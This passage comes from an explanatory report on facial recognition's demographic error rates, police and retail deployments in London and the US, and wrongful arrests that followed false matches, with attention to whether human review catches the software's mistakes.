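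The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's and Cognitec's software on the same volunteers. Idemia's made no errors across a range of thresholds, so the two products are easier to compare at settings where both make mistakes. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software returned a false match in 2.7% of searches overall, with rates of 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. At a threshold of 2212 on its own scale, Idemia's had an overall rate of 2.0%, with 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. The rate for Black women was therefore about 100 times the rate for White women with Cognitec's software, and between three and four times with Idemia's. White men had a higher rate with Idemia's software, at 1.9% compared with zero, because it spread a similar number of errors more evenly across groups.

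### Why the errors are unequal

Missed matches and false matches have largely different causes. NIST explains that a camera can under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, making two pictures of the same person look less alike. The 2019 results fit this. Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches in mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, but in hurried border photographs the rate was higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. But Grother and colleagues warned that differences in the time between mugshots could also have affected the results.

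Camera position also affects accuracy. On the most crowded day of the 2022 trials, NeoFace recognised volunteers shorter than 170 cm in 77% of passes and taller ones in 91%, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers. The user can do more about lighting and camera position than the developer.

Poor images also cause some false matches. When Mansfield changed the detection settings so that NeoFace accepted more faces, including those in poorer images, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 0.25% to 0.30%. But image quality can't be the main reason for the gap between groups, because NIST found large differences in false match rates between groups even with high-quality portraits.

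Higher false match rates on East Asian faces do not seem to arise because those faces are inherently harder to tell apart. If they were, all software should produce more false matches on them, yet a number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Resemblance does affect who gets mistaken for whom. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as random pairs, but that result does not show that faces in one group are more alike than faces in another.

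The Chinese results point to training data, since developers in China probably trained on more East Asian faces. This evidence is indirect because NIST did not see any company's training data. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training data by experiment in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*. They used software to score how strongly each face showed features typical of its labelled ethnic group. Then they removed between 3.5% and 50% of the people from a training set, choosing whom to remove so that the groups' scores became more even. For comparison, they removed the same number at random while keeping equal numbers of people in each group.

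Across more than 65 models, those trained on sets balanced by ethnicity score were fairer and more accurate than those trained on sets of similar size with equal numbers of people from each group. Changing the training faces was therefore enough to change the bias. The experiment also suggests that equal numbers don't guarantee fairness. Its main weakness is that the ethnicity scores came from software that makes mistakes.

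The British tests strengthen the case against the software. Cognitec's and Idemia's algorithms processed the same volunteers' photographs and searched almost the same database, so the faces and cameras can't explain why one algorithm had a much larger gap between groups. The gap between women and men also depends on the algorithm. NIST found more false matches for women across most algorithms, but at a threshold of 2343, Idemia's rate was 0.9% for women and 1.0% for men. Developers choose the training data and the design, so they are responsible for fixing much of the inequality in false matches.

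### Are the leading products now equal?

The industry says the best developers have already fixed the differences in accuracy between groups. In January 2020, ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* cited NIST's finding that group differences in some highly accurate search algorithms were too small to detect. The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade body, made a different argument in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It noted that in one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was ten times higher for Black women than for white men, but was still only 0.1%. It added that weaker algorithms were less likely to reach the market.

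A 0.1% false match rate matters in the large searches that police run. Among 10,000 strangers of the same sex and race as the person in the picture, it would produce about ten false matches, compared with one at the rate for white men. Police would therefore normally need a stricter threshold.

ITIF's claim about the best algorithms is stronger, and the Idemia results support it. But customers do not always run the best algorithm. NIST named Idemia among the exceptions in December 2019, yet six years later British police were still searching with Cognitec's version 5.5, when the company was already selling version 5.9. Cognitec's marketing manager, Elke Oberg, said upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec remains responsible for how version 5.5 performed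 when it was sold, but if Oberg is right, the Home Office shares responsibility for leaving police with an old version.

A good NIST score therefore applies only to the version of the algorithm that was tested, and a customer may have a different one. Grother and colleagues said that owners are responsible for checking their systems, and recommended that they test the installed software on their own images.

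Hardly any of the public evidence of equal accuracy across groups comes from such images. NIST used no pictures from surveillance cameras or the internet in 2019. The British laboratory used mostly good-quality pictures and collected all of each volunteer's pictures within a day or two, so its tests did not cover ageing. When the National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested a live system from another developer, Corsight, it reused the dataset from 2022. The evidence of equal accuracy for four products therefore depends on the same group of about 400 people.

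Police searches often start with a still from a security camera, a doorbell or a dashcam. In November 2026, inspectors reported that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

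Poor pictures can bring the gap between groups back even in good software, because they lower the scores of true matches, which gives users a reason to lower the threshold. The laboratory's figures suggest that if police lowered Idemia's threshold from 3500 to 2010, 9.1% of searches for Black women who are not in the database would return a stranger, compared with 3.2% for White women. The test had so few volunteers that this difference could be due to chance. Finding out how large it is in practice would require repeating the test with the kind of pictures police use.

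## What police, border and shop systems have done in use

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition on real crowds ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six tests from beginning to end and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They sat in the control rooms, spoke to the officers on the street and recorded what happened after each alert. Laboratory tests cannot provide this information because they don't involve officers deciding whether to stop someone.

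### The London trials

The software gave 42 alerts that officers had a chance to act on. Officers in the control room compared the two pictures and rejected 16 as not credible. Police tried to stop the people in the other 26 cases and lost four of them, usually in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 people showed that the software had matched eight correctly and 14 wrongly.

These figures support several error rates. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate, because officers had confirmed only eight of the 42 alerts. The police attacked the study's findings. The 81% figure counts all 20 unchecked alerts as wrong, a reading of the results that Fussey and Murray warn against. If all 20 had been right, 33% of the alerts would have been wrong. The true figure was probably much nearer 81%, since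 officers had looked at 16 of those 20 and did not believe them.

Amazon and the Home Office have both offered human review as a safeguard, and the 14 mistaken stops are also evidence of how well it works. Officers caught many bad alerts, but nearly two thirds of the people they stopped had been misidentified. Fussey and Murray found that officers tended to presume they should intervene.

Other problems came from police records, and better software would not have prevented them. The force assembled its watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. The cameras correctly recognised some people who were listed for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have justified listing them.

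### Seven wrong alerts out of eight, and 12 out of 2,200

The Metropolitan Police began using live facial recognition in regular operations in February 2020. The force's record for Oxford Circus on 27 February shows about 8,600 faces scanned and eight alerts, seven of them false. According to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, the force scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests from the resulting alerts. It reports that 46% of alerts led to an arrest and 0.56% were false, which implies about 2,200 alerts, about 12 of them false.

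| | Oxford Circus, 27 February 2020 | London, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | About 8,600 | Over 3.5 million |
| Alerts | 8 | About 2,200 |
| False alerts | 7 | About 12 |
| False alerts per face scanned | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 290,000 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 87.5% | 0.56% |

Facial recognition cameras at Oxford Circus wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the people they scanned. But they scanned thousands of people and correctly identified only one wanted person, so seven of the eight alerts were wrong.

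By 2025, false alerts had become about 240 times rarer per face, which better software or a stricter threshold could explain. Correct alerts had become more common, rising from one in 8,600 faces in 2020 to roughly one in 1,600, although the 2020 rate is a weak basis for comparison because it rests on a single correct alert. Longer watchlists probably contributed to this increase. In the trials that Fussey and Murray watched, the lists held between 306 and 2,401 entries. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports that the list at one deployment in July 2024 held nearly 50 faces for every face the cameras scanned in five hours. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology, compiled most of her figures from police data and official answers.

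The force's annual report covers a slightly different period, from September 2024 to September 2025. It counts 962 arrests and ten false alerts among more than three million faces, a false alert rate of 0.0003%. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* adds that officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of them. Earlier, in February 2024, a false alert led officers to hold a volunteer youth worker for about 30 minutes near London Bridge, although he showed them identity documents.

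In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, says that most of the people the system flagged "were not wanted for arrest". This is correct, but it does not mean that the software misidentified them, because police also list people who must obey court orders, such as registered sex offenders. An officer may stop one of them, find that he is obeying the order and let him go. Garbett counts 925 people whom police stopped in 2025 without taking further action, compared with 1,130 whom they arrested. Most of the 925 were probably correctly identified, though the stop still took up their time and perhaps embarrassed them.

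None of these figures includes the wanted people the cameras missed. Police can check an alert by asking for identification, but they can't count the people on the list who walked past without setting one off. Only trials with volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's, can measure how many were missed.

A South Wales police officer quoted by Computer Weekly said the force had received no false alerts for several years and had never made a wrongful arrest using facial recognition. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to street furniture such as lampposts for a six-month pilot that began in October 2025. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The OECD's *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns*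 (2026) mentions one reported misidentification. The Met planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

### Eight of the ten were Black

The annual report recorded false alerts involving ten people, eight of whom were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant".

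Whether that is right depends on how many of the people passing the cameras were Black, which the force's statement does not say. In Thornton Heath, a part of Croydon where police used the cameras in 2024, 40.1% of residents are Black, according to the Greater London Authority's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year...* (2025). If every crowd the police scanned had been 40% Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false alert, there would have been only about a 1% chance that eight or more of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The crowds would have had to be about half Black for that chance to reach 5%, the usual cut-off for significance. Few places in London are half Black, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

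The watchlist, rather than the software, could explain this disparity, as in the ACLU's test of Congress. If Black people make up a large share of the watchlist, Black passers-by will have more lookalikes on it. The software may also contribute, since the National Physical Laboratory found more false matches for Black volunteers at loose thresholds. Outsiders could separate the two causes only if the force published the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and of the crowds it scanned.

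### Watchlists and places

A system with equal error rates can still put one group at much greater risk. Imagine a city with 800,000 residents in group A and 200,000 in group B. Police put their cameras where they scan equal numbers from each group, and they use a watchlist with more people from group B. The software gives a false match in one in 10 million comparisons between strangers of the same group, whichever group it is. Matches between the groups are rare enough to ignore. Then:

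expected false alerts = people scanned × watchlist entries from their group ÷ 10,000,000

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| People scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Watchlist entries | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected false alerts | 40 | 60 |
| Residents for each false alert | 20,000 | About 3,300 |

A resident from group B is six times as likely to face a false alert as one from group A. Camera placement quadruples the risk, and the watchlist raises it by a further factor of 1.5. An audit of the software would find no difference between the groups.

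Police in London have also deployed the cameras unevenly. In 2025 they used them 145 times in wards where the share of White residents was below the London average and 86 times in wards where it was above, according to Garbett. Since 2020 the police had used them 75 times in Westminster, 55 times in Croydon and once in Barnet. Ward figures are only a rough guide to who gets scanned, particularly in Westminster, where many people on the street live elsewhere.

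The force says it uses the cameras where the crime is. Its policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the level of crime, or the rise in crime, is in the top quarter for that part of London. Officers may identify hotspots from crime data, intelligence or their own operational experience. The force also says that hotspots often overlap with deprived areas. Targeting hotspots is a reasonable defence of many deployments, but the South East Londoner found that the arrests were not distributed across London in the same way as offences. Local politics may also have some influence on where the cameras are used. Islington's council voted in July 2024 to ask police to stop using them there, and the borough had no deployments in 2025. Newham's council passed a similar motion in January 2023, but police have since used the cameras there 31 times.

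Figures that the police gave to the news organisation Liberty Investigates, cited by Garbett, show that the watchlists contained an average of 105 people under 18. Some children on police lists were as young as 12.

Unequal burdens can also come from the matches a system misses. Essex Police, which had used software from the developer Corsight, stopped its deployments after early results from research it had commissioned, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that, at a threshold that prevented false identifications of Black people, the system more often missed wanted people who were not Black. A wanted Black person was therefore more likely to be caught than a white person wanted for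 the same offence. The police would be enforcing the law unequally even though both people were wanted.

Police choose where to use the systems and which names to look for, so developers can fairly say that users are responsible for this part of the harm. But the gap in Essex came from how the software scored faces, and the police could only move the threshold or stop using the software.

### What the police gain

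The Metropolitan Police says that by October 2025 live facial recognition had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and that more than 1,000 of the people arrested had been charged or cautioned. Over a quarter of the arrests in the latest year involved violence against women and girls. In July 2025 the cameras in Lewisham picked out a registered sex offender whose court order banned him from hiding his internet history. Officers found that he was using an application that hid it, and he went to prison. At that summer's Notting Hill Carnival, police arrested 61 people, one of whom the courts had wanted for almost ten years for harassing a woman.

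The arrest of the man from the Carnival is good evidence of a benefit, because ordinary methods had failed for a decade. The total is harder to interpret, since some of the 1,400 people would have been caught anyway, at home or in a routine stop. To estimate the cameras' effect, researchers would need to compare similar areas with and without them, and count the officers' time in both. The police have not supplied the information needed for this. When Garbett asked what deployments cost, the Mayor of London replied that the force does not collect specific costs, and the force declined to say how many officers attend. In 2023 it had put the cost of the software and equipment at £500,000. The cameras may make officers more productive, as the force claims, but nobody outside the force can check this.

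Theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest, followed by breaches of court orders and bail. The annual report lists no arrests for terrorism, although police and developers usually justify the technology by citing the most serious offences. One case the force publicised was that of a 36-year-old woman wanted for failing to appear in court over an assault in 2004, when she was about 15.

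Developers often cite finding missing people as a benefit, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page lists safeguarding vulnerable people among the technology's purposes. But officers told Garbett in 2026 that the watchlists contained no missing people, and the force had never given a search for a missing person as the reason for a deployment. Other kinds of facial recognition search may well help find missing people, but live scanning of London's streets has not yet done so.

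Results also vary widely between operations. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system gave only one false match, but no arrests came directly from it. Croydon's cameras scanned slightly fewer people and led to 173 arrests. A low rate of false matches is therefore weak evidence that a deployment is worth its cost. That depends much more on whether wanted people walk past and officers are there to stop them.

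### Who American police search for

Most facial recognition searches by American police use recorded images rather than live video. Few departments publish figures on who is in those images, but Detroit's police report them weekly to a civilian oversight board. Between January and late June 2020, they ran 70 searches. The person in the image was Black in 68 of them, and the police recorded no race for the other two.

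About 78% of Detroit's residents are Black, so the city's makeup alone does not explain the figures. However, the department allows searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, so the right comparison is with the suspects in those crimes. If nearly all the suspects caught on camera were Black, the officers may have treated every case alike. Either way, Black people bear most of the risk when a search goes wrong. In June 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone.

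Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared arrest rates for Black and white people in more than 1,000 American cities. The racial gap was wider in cities whose police used facial recognition, after statistical adjustment for other differences between those cities and the rest.

The study cannot show that facial recognition widened the gap. Police forces choose whether to buy it, and those that do may already have more money, more surveillance equipment or a more aggressive style of policing. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. The data also cover all arrests in a city without showing which began with a facial recognition search, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish false matches from correct matches in heavily policed areas.

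The small number of arrests that searches could have produced is another reason for doubt. Even if all 70 of Detroit's searches had led to arrests, they would have made up a small part of the thousands of arrests the city's police make each year. Washington County searched much more often, but its searches led to only dozens of arrests. Numbers like these could hardly change a whole city's arrest rates, so much of the gap that Johnson and colleagues found probably reflects differences between the police forces that buy the technology and those that don't. Following the same cities before and after they adopted it would be a better test.

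### Rite Aid's shops

According to a Federal Trade Commission complaint filed in December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live facial recognition in hundreds of its stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft or other trouble. When a customer appeared to match someone on the watchlist, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. Employees might then follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police.

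Rite Aid's staff built the watchlist, which held tens of thousands of people. The company told store security workers to add as many people as they could. Many of the pictures were poor because they came from security cameras or employees' phones. Rite Aid could list people without a court finding that they had done anything wrong, and it generally kept the entries indefinitely.

The Commission alleged that some of the resulting alerts could not have been correct. Over five days, a single entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. In another case, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as a white woman with blonde hair. Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. Employees usually could not see the software's confidence score for a match.

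Rite Aid used facial recognition disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of all its stores but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition. The Commission also alleged that alerts were more likely to be false in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

Rite Aid settled the case, so no court tested the evidence. The company said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. If the Commission was right, most of the fault lay with Rite Aid as the user, because it chose the stores, filled the watchlist with bad pictures and failed to test the system before relying on it. But one of its suppliers had stated in the contract that it gave no assurance of the product's accuracy. A developer that sells software on those terms to a shop with no expertise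 has good reason to expect trouble.

### A face search on an immigration officer's phone

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration officers began using in 2025. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs for a match and returns a name and other details, which may include immigration status. According to internal documents obtained by the news site 404 Media, the search covers about 200 million images, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs officers take for 15 years, including those of US citizens. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security named NEC as the supplier in a list of its AI systems. The Metropolitan Police also uses NEC's software.

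NEC's algorithms have done very well in NIST's tests, but scanning faces on a street in poor light is harder than matching two official portraits. The size of the database also matters. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, a search of 200 million pictures of other people would return two false matches on average, unless the software adjusts its scores for large databases.

In a federal court case in Oregon, an officer testified about scanning a handcuffed woman. The app gave two different names for her, and 404 Media reported that both were wrong. One case can't show how often this happens, and the government has published no count of false matches. Someone an officer scans and releases may never learn what name came up.

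How officers treat a match matters more in US immigration enforcement than in London, where an alert leads to an identity check. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said immigration officials had told the committee that they regarded a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. An officer could then disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was American, so someone who had been misidentified could not rely on the evidence most likely to expose the mistake.

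Illinois and Chicago sued the department on 12 January 2026 over its immigration operations, including its use of Mobile Fortify. They said in their complaint that officers had already used the app more than 100,000 times.

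## Wrongful arrests after a false match

On the evening of 9 January 2020, Detroit police handcuffed Robert Williams in his driveway while his wife and two young daughters watched. The warrant accused him of stealing watches, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. This was the first publicly reported case of a false match leading to a wrongful arrest, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. It is unusually well documented because Williams sued, and his lawyers questioned under oath the people who had run the search.

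### From a shop camera to a jail cell

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes, wearing a baseball cap, and the cameras never got a clear view of his face. Williams's lawyers wrote in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the city's police did nothing for five months. Then a detective asked for a facial recognition search as the first step in the investigation.

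*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), written for Williams's lawyers, reconstructs the search, which the Michigan State Police ran for Detroit. A state police employee chose one of three stills, cropped it and compared it with about 49 million images, including photos from current and expired driving licences. The search used algorithms from the developers Rank One Computing and NEC. The state police also tried a separate FBI system.

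| Search | Images returned | Where Williams appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Rank One | 243 | Ninth, in a photograph from an expired licence |
| NEC | 243 | Nowhere |
| FBI system | 0 | Nowhere |

Williams's current licence photograph was in the state database too, but neither algorithm returned it.

A state police analyst then made the decisive choice, picking Williams over the eight candidates ranked above him and judging that several of his features were consistent with the thief's. The analyst also graded the still as "poor" and recorded that the hairline, ears, eyebrows, chin and overall shape of the face were not visible. A supervisor received the two pictures at noon on 11 March 2019 and approved the match four minutes later.

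The report sent to Detroit's police carried a notice in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause, the standard of evidence that American police need for an arrest. It did not include the similarity score or the other candidates, and the police did not ask for them.

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case in May, wanted a witness to confirm the match. A sales assistant had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. Bussa therefore showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the video. Another detective had already told her about the facial recognition match. While both detectives stood beside her, she compared the photographs with a still she had brought and chose Williams.

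The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) defines an eyewitness identification as one made from memory by somebody who saw the event. The contractor had not seen the theft. She was using the same footage, not her memory, to repeat the comparison that the software and the state analyst had already made.

Bussa wrote his warrant request that day. He reported that facial recognition had produced "a hit" and that the contractor had picked Williams out. According to the complaint, he did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness, that the still was blurred or that the match was to an expired licence. A supervisor from the timekeeping office with no investigative experience signed the request, and a magistrate approved it without seeing the video.

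Nobody had checked where Williams was during the theft. He had been driving home from work, outside Detroit. By the time of his arrest, the department had banned face searches for non-violent thefts, but it had not reviewed its existing leads. Officers realised their mistake when Williams held the still up beside his face during questioning. They said they had no authority to release him, so he stayed in jail for about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

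Most of this account comes from Williams's lawyers and the expert they paid, and no trial tested it. But James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, called the detective's efforts "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The county prosecutor also apologised and said her office should not have issued the case based on that investigation, PBS reported.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000, according to Insurance Journal (2024), without admitting liability. The other terms, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), follow the failures in his case closely:

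- Police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on the basis of a match alone or a match plus a line-up. They need other reliable evidence and the written approval of two commanding officers.
- They may not hold a photo line-up until they have independent evidence against the suspect. The line-up may not include the photograph that the search returned, and officers may not tell the witness about the search.
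- Only a person who saw the culprit may view a line-up. An officer who does not know which picture shows the suspect presents them one at a time, and the witness records how confident he or she is.
- If prosecutors bring charges, they must receive the search report. It has to show the original image, describe any defects or editing, and say how many other photographs of the same person were in the database.
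- The department must audit the arrests and warrants that followed its searches between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any without independent evidence.

The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not weaken the rules before then. Police can still run facial recognition searches, though Williams told reporters he would have preferred them not to use the technology at all.

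Bussa was also the defendant in a second wrongful-arrest suit, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, which Detroit settled for $110,000 two months later (Kamani, 2026).

### Why a lookalike spoils a line-up

In an ordinary line-up, police suspect someone for a reason other than his face, such as stolen goods found in his car. They then add "fillers", innocent people who look similar. If the suspect is innocent too, there is no particular reason for him to look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

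Face search software picks a suspect out of millions of people because he resembles the culprit. A witness shown a lineup will then tend to choose whoever looks most like the culprit, which is probably the suspect. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, called the result "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the suspect is guilty before the line-up, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. Then:

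odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × (chance of the pick if guilty ÷ chance of the pick if innocent)

| How police found the suspect | Chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty once picked |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to his face | 17% (one in six) | 32% |
| Face search | 60% | 11% |

When a face search produced the suspect, a witness's choice of that person barely changes the odds that they are the culprit. Even an honest witness with a good memory or a careful officer can mistake an innocent suspect for the culprit.

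Porcha Woodruff's case shows how much weight a court may still give a line-up that police put together after a face search. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours. The victim had picked her from such a line-up, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant, according to Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013*. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Her lawyer planned to appeal. The rules Detroit accepted in 2024 would have required more evidence before the line-up.

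### Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon

In April and May 2025 a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. A facial recognition search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. A detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and concluded from the face, build and hair that they were the same woman, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody from the detective's department contacted her. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was looking after four children.

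She was in jail for 163 days, until 24 December, though news reports give figures ranging from five months to six. She spent the first 108 days in Tennessee. According to PPC Land, Fargo's detective did not learn until 5 December that she had been moved to North Dakota. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she lost her home, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills from jail.

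Lipps is suing the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew she did not fit the description of the woman in the video. She also says the match came from the photograph on the fake identity card, not the camera footage, and that Heck did not disclose this. If the card showed someone other than the woman using it, even a correct match would have led police to the wrong person.

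Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI* (2026) reports that Fargo's police have admitted errors in the investigation. But their chief pointed out that the state's attorney had asked for the warrant and a judge had found probable cause. FindLaw adds that Lipps waited so long in Tennessee because she tried to contest her extradition. These are fair points about liability, though neither the prosecutor nor the judge could assess facts that the detective may have left out.

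Police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 for an attempt to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. He spent a night in jail. His lawyers say in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a facial recognition search using grainy footage had put him on a list of possible matches, and that the investigating officer treated this as a near-certain identification. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Dillon needed almost a year to clear the arrest from his record.

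Police notes described the result as a "93% match", according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*. A similarity score measures how closely two pictures resemble each other, not the chance that they show the same person, let alone that the person committed a crime. But an officer who reads "93% match" in a case file could easily mistake it for such a probability, and the display's designers can prevent this by not showing scores as percentages.

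### The ruling in Kentucky

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. According to *Federal judge rules detective can be sued for jailing man* (in the newsletter Uniting Now, 2026), the software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer settled on Osorio, and police arrested and jailed him. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

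Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he got Osorio's name.

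Judge Meredith has not found Kilmer liable. When a defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio still has to prove his account. For now, Meredith has also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, though they may find his reasoning persuasive.

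The ruling also does not settle how much corroboration is enough. Woodruff lost her case in Detroit after a victim picked her from a line-up, whereas Kilmer, on Osorio's account, had no evidence except the match. A detective who wanted to satisfy Meredith's rule with the least effort might show a witness the lookalike.

### Does a person really check the lead?

Police forces and developers often respond to these cases by saying that a match is only a lead, which a person must check. This is a sensible rule for investigators, but it works as a defence of the product only if officers follow it and their checks can catch mistakes.

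Officers have often ignored warnings that a facial recognition match is not a positive identification. The ACLU of Maryland wrote that police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. Police received one in Williams's case, and the departments in Florence and Jacksonville Beach both had policies that treated matches as leads. Lipps alleges that Fargo's department had no policy at all.

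Known wrongful arrests are a poor sample for judging how often police arrest someone on a match alone, since they come to light only when something has gone wrong. *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), examined records from 23 police departments that had kept detailed accounts of their searches. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people the software suggested, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. Some of those people may have been guilty, and departments with detailed records may not be typical. Still, about two thirds of the departments examined had made such an arrest at least once, so a developer can hardly treat the practice as a rare lapse.

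Officers who do check a match may only compare the faces again, and experiments suggest this is a weak safeguard. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), the psychologist David White and colleagues showed people lists of possible matches from a system that screens Australian passport applications. The participants were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, though a group of specialist examiners was 20 percentage points more accurate than both.

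Knowing the software's result can also sway the person checking it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. This moved the ratings a full step on the scale towards the earlier judgement, whichever source it supposedly came from. The volunteers still told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair as a match if they believed a computer or another person had already accepted it.

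These experiments tested only the comparison of faces, but detectives can also check other evidence. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, told A&E that police should treat a match like an anonymous tip, by checking the person's alibi or getting a warrant for phone location records. In Lipps's case, he said, they had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA. These checks work because they do not depend on appearance. The detectives in the Williams and Lipps cases instead took a second look at the resemblance that had misled them.

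Judges who review warrants can be another safeguard, but only if police disclose that they used facial recognition. According to Biometric Update, Louisiana officers obtained warrants for a man named Reid by citing "a credible source" and did not mention the software. Reid received $200,000 after his wrongful arrest. Biometric Update also reported that in a murder case, police left out of their affidavit that a Clearview search had returned other people besides the suspect. The judge excluded the match, and prosecutors appealed.

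### Fifteen people, and an unknown number of others

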